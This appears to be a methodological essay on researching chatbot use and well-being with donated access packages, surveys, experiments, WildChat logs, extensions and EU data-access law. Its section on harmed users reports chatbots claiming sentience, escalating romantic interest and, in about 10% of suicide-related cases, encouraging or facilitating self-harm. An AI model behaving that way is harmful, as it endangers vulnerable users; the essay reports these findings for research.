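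Gradual rollouts are better for research. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to five chatbots every day. On 27 September 2026, its Mistral account moved to a new interface, in which the most visible difference was a renamed option. Mistral's comments became about three times as long, and its judgements became more cautious. Mistral had been moving accounts in phases since 14 September, so for a while some people had the new version and others didn't. If the order was unrelated to people's habits, those still waiting would make an excellent comparison group. Researchers would need to know when each donor's account moved, but such a large jump in reply length might be visible in the chats.

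### Adding repeated surveys

Even a perfect comparison group shows only how the chats changed, not how the users changed. Software can estimate loneliness or well-being from people's messages, but Mitchell and colleagues consider these estimates weak approximations that may not carry over to other settings.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and this sustained use went with lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for initial well-being. The link was weak. Initial use one standard deviation higher predicted well-being only 0.03 standard deviations lower through sustained use. The researchers think chatbots displace time with other people, since heavier users reported less of it.

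This is better evidence than a single survey, but the order of events is still unclear because the follow-up measures of chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all come from the second survey. Someone might have lost a close friend in the spring, become unhappy, and only then turned to a chatbot. The 63% of participants who didn't return for the second survey may also differ from those who did. Participants also reported their own chatbot use.

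Donated chats could show how people used an assistant between well-being surveys. Suppose 300 people complete a well-being questionnaire every three months for a year and then donate their access packages. For each person, researchers could check whether well-being is lower than usual after a period of heavy use, and whether heavy use follows a period of low well-being. If they find only the second pattern, unhappiness is probably driving use, though something else, such as losing a job, could still cause both.

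A package can include old chats, but a questionnaire can't reliably measure how lonely someone felt last March. Researchers should therefore start the surveys as early as possible, even if they only request packages at the end. Requesting packages throughout the study gives a more complete record, but donors may write differently because they know researchers will read their chats. This doesn't affect chats from before they joined the study.

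Chats also contain details that people might not think to report, such as who wrote first. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a study of conversations with a companion app, the companion wrote first on 217 of the 430 days participants used it. If a questionnaire covered only how often people chatted, researchers couldn't tell whether they were seeking out the companion or replying to it.

### What randomisation added

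Phang and colleagues combined chat logs and surveys with an experiment. They used automated tools to analyse more than three million ChatGPT conversations and collected survey answers from 4,076 users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in detail.

Participants received special ChatGPT accounts and had to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to personal topics, non-personal topics or free choice, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the user). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

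Donated chats alone would probably have led Phang and colleagues to the wrong conclusion about voice conversations. In their logs of ordinary use, most signs of emotional engagement appeared between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. Karnam and colleagues found a similar difference in companion use and suggested that voice invites people to treat ChatGPT as a social partner. But when Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more of these signs. They concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

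However, the study didn't randomise how much participants chatted with ChatGPT beyond a required minimum. Those who chose to spend more time with it were lonelier at the end and saw other people less. But participants who had less contact with others at the start also went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, so a lack of contact may have led to some of the heavier use.

After adjusting for time spent chatting, people assigned to either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. But the assignment also affected how long people chatted, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who chats for six minutes a day by text is therefore unusually keen compared with the rest of their group, unlike someone who does so with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time compares these different kinds of people and loses some of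 the benefit of randomisation. The cleanest estimate would compare the groups as assigned, without this adjustment.

Participants as a whole became a little less lonely and spent less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out.

Another difficulty is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the next time. People who had little contact with others at the start tended to have more by the end, and those who had a lot tended to have less. If a donation study recruits people at a low point in their lives, they would probably improve whatever their assistant did.

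Outside researchers could run a similar experiment with people's own accounts. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, chatting late at night was more common among donors with symptoms of depression. Researchers might, for example, recruit people who often chat late at night and ask a random half to stop after 11 p.m. for a month. The packages would show everyone's earlier habits and who followed the instruction.

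Suppose loneliness falls by 0.06 points more in the group that received the instruction, and the packages show that 60% of that group complied. If nobody in the other group stopped, the estimated effect among those who complied is 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or 0.10 points. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who ignored it. The researchers would also have to ask whether anyone switched to another assistant at night.

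### Donated transcripts and a four-week study

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used donated transcripts to find participants for a controlled study. The researchers surveyed 303 Americans who used Replika or Character.AI, and 167 of them shared their chat records for a $15 bonus. The researchers used the records to confirm that people had an AI companion, then invited 139 people whose chats covered more than a month to try a new bot.

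The bot ran on GPT-4.1 with only a brief instruction to listen and respond as a companion, and it could use each person's earlier sessions. Once a week for four weeks, participants chatted with it and rated it on the scales they had already used for their own companion. The study had 110 participants in the first week and 84 in the last.

People who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new bot. So if donated chats make someone seem attached to ChatGPT from the first week, they may have brought that attachment from another app, whose chats aren't in their ChatGPT package.

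Hwang and colleagues also report that, from the third week, people's ratings of the bot moved closer to their ratings of their own companions. They conclude that as few as four conversations can create the kind of relationship people have with their own companion. The table shows the estimated gap between the two ratings on four of their measures. A smaller gap means people saw the bot as more like their own companion.

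| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Perceived ability to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The gaps shrank after the second week, but mostly back to about their first-week size. This looks more like a dip and a recovery than a growing relationship. If the people who dropped out liked the bot least, their departure could explain part of the recovery. The study also had no comparison group, such as one whose bot forgot each conversation, so it can't show what caused the changes.

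The transcripts were useful for studying exposure. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed how the bot responded to users who were distressed or sought help. Over the four weeks, the bot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. It ran on GPT-4.1 throughout, so a new model can't explain the change. The bot may have been responding to the growing record of earlier chats, or participants may have begun to write differently. Researchers who found such a change in a donated chat history could easily mistake it for the effect of a model update.

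Chu and colleagues also used the donated transcripts to compare the GPT-4.1 bot with Replika and Character.AI. After they removed very short chats and roleplay unconnected to the user's real life, only 145 of the 553 transcripts were left. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika more often asked questions and offered warmth. They treat these as differences between the datasets, not necessarily between the products, because the Replika users had chosen which chats to share and the GPT-4.1 users were taking part in a study.

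### Cases chosen because something went wrong

Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported psychological harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so their 19 logs cannot be used to estimate how common delusions are.

Such cases can show how a harm might develop. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The logs also show how users and chatbots reinforced each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

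Some findings about exposure don't need a comparison group. When users mentioned suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged them or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases. In about 10%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm, and those replies were dangerous whether or not the user acted on them.

These logs alone can't show the risk to an ordinary user. In 18 of the 19, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or presented itself as sentient. To know whether such claims are a warning sign, researchers also need to know how often other people see them. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 users develops serious delusions, and that 18 in 19 of those users have seen such claims.

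| Share of all users who see the claims | Risk for those who see them | Risk for those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 in 10,000 | 0.06 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1.9 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| 95% | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The 19 logs are equally compatible with the top row, where the claims are a strong warning sign, and the bottom row, where they are not a warning sign.

InVivoGPT suggests that milder versions of these claims are very common. ChatGPT expressed an inner state, such as being glad, in its messages to the study's donors almost as often as chatbots claimed or implied sentience in the harmed users' logs. The two studies define their categories differently, and "I'm glad that helped" is much milder than claiming to have a soul. But donors averaged more than 2,700 turns each, so nearly all of them must have seen a message of the milder kind. Researchers should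 therefore compare how frequent and how extreme the claims are, not whether they ever appear.

Collecting more cases doesn't supply the missing comparison. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm and rates 102 of them (55%) as involving delusions. This doesn't show what share of users, or even of harmed users, become delusional, because people with dramatic experiences are probably more likely to report them.

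A case-control study would be a good next step. For each harmed user, researchers could find several donors who used the same model about as much in the same months but reported no harm, and label all the logs with the same software. If the harm is rare, the ratio of the odds of exposure in the two groups is close to the relative risk. To learn how many users are harmed, researchers would still need to survey a broad sample.

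They would also have to consider whether the delusion or the chatbot's answers came first. Someone who already believes that a chatbot is conscious will probably ask it about its feelings, and so get more answers about them. The most informative comparison is therefore between chats from before the first signs of delusion and chats from the same stage of the other donors' histories.

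## How independent of the provider is this record, compared with the alternatives?

A company can influence the evidence about its own product by producing the record, deciding what goes into it, choosing whose data to study, analysing the data, or stopping publication. The table shows who has each kind of control over access packages and four other sources.

| Source | Who produces the record? | Who decides what it includes? | Who chooses the people? | Who analyses it? | Can the provider stop publication? |
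|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access package | Provider | Provider, then the donor | Researchers and donors | Researchers | No |
| Provider's own study | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, sometimes with academics | Yes |
| Public log, such as WildChat | The site that hosts the chatbot | The site's operators | Users who accept the site's terms | Anyone | No |
| Browser extension | Researchers' software | Researchers | Researchers and participants | Researchers | No |
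| Survey | Participants | Researchers | Researchers and participants | Researchers | No |

The provider can't choose who donates an access package, but it can affect who finishes the request, even without knowing that the study exists. When Hase and colleagues requested packages from six platforms in May 2024, Twitter/X was the only one where users might have to send a copy of their ID. They warn that such checks may put off people who worry about privacy. Platforms also run experiments on the design of their pages, so two donors may face different steps.

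OpenAI can also affect the analysis if researchers use its models for labelling. Karnam and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether ChatGPT was steering its users, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used GPT-5-mini. Their labels may be unbiased, but a study that aims to be independent of OpenAI should check this by having another company's model label some of the same chats.

### Why a package might be independent enough

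A provider that falsified its packages would take a large risk for little gain. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating the right of access. The provider also doesn't know which users will donate their packages, so to mislead researchers it would have to mislead everyone who exports their data, including users who compare the file with what they see in the app and developers who write software to read it.

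The packages also contain information that a company protecting its reputation would have removed, which makes that information more believable than anything that flatters the company. For example, Dash and colleagues found health details among ChatGPT's saved memories, although OpenAI says ChatGPT should not save such details unless the user asks it to.

The parts of a package also have to be consistent with each other. Someone who removed a reply from a ChatGPT file would have to repair the links between the messages around it. A company could do this convincingly for millions of users, but it probably has little reason to when it can simply store less.

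### Why it might not be

Storing less data is the bigger problem, because it is legal. The right of access covers only what a provider holds, so a company that found donated chats inconvenient could shorten its retention period, and future packages would contain less history. Shortening it for good reasons, such as privacy, would have the same effect on research.

Providers also define what their data mean. Hase and colleagues point out that YouTube's packages list videos the user has "seen" without explaining whether a video counts once it appears on screen or only after it has played for a while. Similarly, if a user stops an AI assistant's reply halfway through, the provider decides whether the chat history keeps the part that appeared, the full text or nothing.

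Instagram translates the variable names in its packages into the user's language, so a script written for English packages may miss data in German ones. A researcher who overlooks this could report a difference between English and German users that is only an artifact of the script.

Having many donors doesn't solve this, because the same software writes all the packages. A thousand of them can be consistent and still lack the same field. The law is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because regulators often depend on complaints, and users can't complain about data they don't know exists. The audit in late 2024 found that Instagram's package left out watched Reels, more than six years after the GDPR began to apply.

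An access package is strong evidence that the assistant wrote the replies it contains, but weak evidence that something missing from it never happened. If a package contains a reply urging someone to quit their job, the assistant almost certainly wrote it, unless the donor edited the file. If a package contains no safety warnings, the user may never have received one, or the export may leave them out. Evidence of a trend is somewhere in between, because it depends on the assumption that the provider left out the same things throughout.

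### What providers publish themselves

OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, has the same title as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's paper but uses the company's own data. According to Karnam and colleagues, it estimated that a tenth of the world's population was using ChatGPT by July 2025. Most conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information or writing, and non-work use was growing faster than work use. A sample of 300 or 1,252 donors can't support estimates for the whole world.

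Anthropic built Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, to study conversations with Claude without having staff read them. Claude summarises the conversations, software groups similar ones, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. In 2025 Anthropic published reports on how students and educators use Claude and on its role in different kinds of work. Anthropic's findings resemble OpenAI's but show more coding. Karnam and colleagues think this is because Claude is good at coding. If they are right, each company's figures describe its own customers better than they describe AI users in general.

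Clio's design protects users, but outsiders can't check whether a conversation grouped under emotional support was a real request for help or a scene from a novel.

A provider also decides which questions to study and which results to publish. If a company publishes reports on coding and education, outsiders can't tell whether it has also studied dependence and withheld the results. Providers sometimes publish uncomfortable findings, as OpenAI did in its study with the MIT Media Lab, but outsiders still don't know how many other studies a company has left unpublished.

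### Can the law open the provider's own data?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, gives researchers a way to obtain data from the largest platforms and search engines. Until recently, researchers couldn't use it to study AI assistants. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service among the 28 in the law's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet rely on the law to get data about ChatGPT.

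Article 40 of the DSA offers researchers two kinds of access. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on the service, such as public posts, but not private chats. Article 40(4) is more promising because the data may include internal records. Researchers apply to a national regulator, the Irish one in OpenAI's case, and if it approves the request, the company must provide the data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and make their results freely available.

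Such a request could cover data that access packages seem to lack, such as safety scores or which experiment an account was in. It would also give the regulator some of OpenAI's control over what the record includes. But OpenAI would still extract the data, and it can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens its security or trade secrets. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that access must also be proportionate and respect confidentiality.

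The research must also aim to help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or judge what the company is doing about them. The Commission's list of these risks includes harm to users' physical and mental well-being, so a study of whether ChatGPT makes people lonely could qualify.

However, it isn't clear that the designation covers ordinary chats. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets it as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the question more open. They note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its users, and that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". But the law also requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat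 function could be one.

Researchers studying people who talk to ChatGPT about loneliness would have a fairly strong case for access if ChatGPT searched the web before answering. If it answered from the model alone, as it probably does in most companion chats, OpenAI could object that the conversation has nothing to do with a search engine. Researchers already have a precedent for AI answers within search. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

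Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), users of some services can have their data sent continuously, and free of charge, to another organisation they authorise. The Act covers only services for which the Commission has designated a very large digital company as a "gatekeeper". A donor could authorise a university once, and the researchers would receive new data for as long as the donor agreed. This is close to what Hase and colleagues ask for, and it already works for some social media. The European Commission's *DMA Review* Q&A page says that around 40 outside developers have connected to these data-transfer tools, including one called Smart Data Donation Service.

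As of April 2026, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) didn't cover any standalone AI assistant. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers and 23 services. The list includes Google and Microsoft for services such as Google Search and Windows, but not for Gemini or Copilot, and it doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The DMA does cover AI features built into a listed service, so records of someone's AI use in Google Search may be easier to transfer than their chats in the Gemini app.

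The Commission could add an assistant in two ways. It could classify it as a "virtual assistant", a category that lawmakers wrote with Siri and Alexa in mind, and it plans to assess whether some AI services qualify. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* quotes the definition, which requires software that answers questions and, based on them, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". An assistant that books a table through another company's website fits this more easily than one that only answers questions. The Commission could also treat ChatGPT as a search engine, as the DSA now does. Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer consider that far-fetched, although OpenAI would have to meet further thresholds. Gatekeepers have six months to comply after designation, so even a quick decision wouldn't help researchers for some time.

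With continuous transfers, the provider would still produce the record and choose its fields, so the record would not be independent. But like repeated packages, continuous transfers would preserve chats that later disappear from the account. Researchers could also see what day the format changed, which is hard to work out from a single package.

### WildChat and the problem of being watched

Researchers can avoid relying on the provider's records by running a chatbot themselves. WildChat came from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their conversations collected. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest release, WildChat-4.8M, runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and includes the full text, time, model and country of each conversation. The site produced these logs itself, so OpenAI had no say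 in what they contain. However, the public version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic and removes personal details that software detected, so someone studying abusive or sexual chats might miss the conversations they need.

WildChat is much bigger than any collection of donated packages, but few of its users stayed for long. Karnam and colleagues counted 2.64 million users, about 95% of whom had only one conversation. Only 837 had used WildChat enough to qualify for InVivoGPT. The table compares a random 300 of those 837 with InVivoGPT's donors.

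| Average | WildChat users | InVivoGPT donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 418 | 461 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Active time | 333 days | 714 days |

InVivoGPT covers people for longer than WildChat does, partly because WildChat had been running for only about 840 days, while the donated chats span more than 1,100. But even if the donors' average coverage is shortened in proportion, it stays above 500 days.

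The evidence that its donors chatted more intensively is weaker. "Active time" probably means the time between someone's first and last message, since 461 conversations are unlikely to cover 714 separate days. Dividing the averages gives about 3.9 turns a day for the donors, only slightly more than the 3.3 for the WildChat users. The WildChat users started almost twice as many conversations a day, but theirs were shorter on average.

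How WildChat identifies people could also explain some of the gap. Its metadata include a hashed IP address, whereas an access package belongs to one account. If researchers count each address as a user, they split someone who chats at home and at the office into two people with shorter histories, and they could merge several people who share a connection into one.

Karnam and colleagues also object to WildChat because, they argue, people behave differently when they know they are being watched. The 2024 study they cite, by Saha and colleagues, is about social media. Their own comparison doesn't test the claim, because WildChat users differ from the donors in too many other ways, such as why they came and which website they used. The concern is still reasonable, since someone who has just agreed to share their chats with the public may decide not to ask about a rash or an affair.

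Donated histories avoid this for chats from before the study, though not for any that people write after agreeing to donate again.

WildChat is still useful for checking a result from access packages. Ma and colleagues studied its 37,845 conversations from Australia and found that self-expression, which in their scheme includes personal reflection, small talk and roleplay, became more common over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a similar rise in donated packages. OpenAI compiled the packages but not WildChat, so a change in its export is unlikely to explain both rises. However, the Australian trend could come from new users with different habits, and a change in OpenAI's models could have affected both groups, since both used them.

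Disagreements are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues compared their results with OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT users worldwide, using the company's own categories. The Australian chats were more often about work and more often asked the chatbot to produce something. Australians in general may use ChatGPT this way, or people who look for a free website may have different needs. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that either record is wrong.

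### Extensions, surveys and simulated users

A browser extension can record an assistant's replies as they appear on screen. It can also capture things a package may lack, such as a warning that disappears after a few seconds or a prompt the user deletes before sending. The researchers decide what to record and can publish the code for others to check.

Some extensions are less independent. *Chatbot Data Donation Tool*, a research extension with a Stanford contact address, collects "chat history on chatbot platforms", according to its Chrome Web Store page. Like an access package, an extension that copies old chats from the provider's website can retrieve only what the provider still stores. Only live recording creates a separate record, and it starts on the day of installation, so a team that wants three years of data has to wait three years. Participants also know throughout that they are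 being recorded. Extensions for desktop browsers miss chats in phone apps, and they can stop working when the provider redesigns its website.

Surveys don't need any data from the provider and can ask about things that never appear in a chat. But people forget, and they may not want to admit how much they use AI. Karnam and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ling and colleagues, which found that people underreport their AI use for this reason.

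Surveys can also seem to disagree with logs because surveys count users while logs count conversations. In the survey of InVivoGPT's donors, 45% said they used ChatGPT for medical advice, but only about a tenth of their conversations were about health. Both can be true, since many donors might ask about health only occasionally. It would be more revealing to check whether the donors who reported asking for medical advice were the ones whose packages contained such requests.

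Mitchell and colleagues also discuss having a language model play the user over many sessions. Researchers control everything in these simulations and can test dangerous replies without exposing anyone to them. But most simulations cover only a few sessions, and they become less realistic as they get longer. Researchers can use them to study how an assistant responds to someone who becomes more and more isolated, but not whether the assistant makes real people isolated.

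### Checking one record against another

Each source misses different things, so researchers can learn more from two records of the same chats than from one. Suppose a donor installs an extension that records every prompt she sends from her laptop in March. In April she requests her access package, and the researchers match the prompts in the two records by text and time.

| | In the package | Not in the package |
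|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the extension | 380 | 20 |
| Not recorded by the extension | 190 | Unknown |

The extension recorded 400 prompts, and 380 of them (95%) are in the package. The donor explains that 16 of the missing prompts came from temporary chats or chats she had deleted. The export lost the other four, about 1% of the 384 it should have returned. An audit account can also measure this kind of loss, but the extension measures it during a real person's normal use.

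The extension missed 190 of the prompts in the package, a third of the total. She sent most of them from her phone.

Researchers can even estimate how many prompts are missing from both. If the package contains 95% of her phone prompts as well, the 190 it returned came from about 200, so ten are missing from both records. The general formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ is the number of prompts in the extension's log, n₂ the number in the package, m the number in both, and N the estimated total. Here N is 400 × 570 ÷ 380, or 600. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked ones they catch the next time.

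The estimate is right only if the package is equally complete for prompts the extension recorded and prompts it didn't. If the export drops voice chats and she uses voice only on her phone, neither record will contain them, and the true number could be far higher than 600. Asking her to record her phone's screen for a few days would reveal the problem.

Researchers can do this kind of check without reading anyone's chats. The extension can turn each message into a short code, called a hash, and keep only the code and the time. Software on the donor's computer later hashes the messages in the package and reports how many codes match. Identical texts always produce the same code, but a single extra space changes it, so the software has to standardise the formatting first. Short messages such as "yes" need extra protection, because anyone could guess the text, hash it and look for a matching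 code.

The two records together could also test whether being watched changes what people write. Researchers could have 200 people install the extension on randomly chosen dates over two months, then collect packages covering the weeks before and after each installation. Suppose personal topics fall from 12% of chats before installation to 9% just afterwards, but stay at 12% among people still waiting to install the extension. The live recording would then be the likely cause of the three-point drop.
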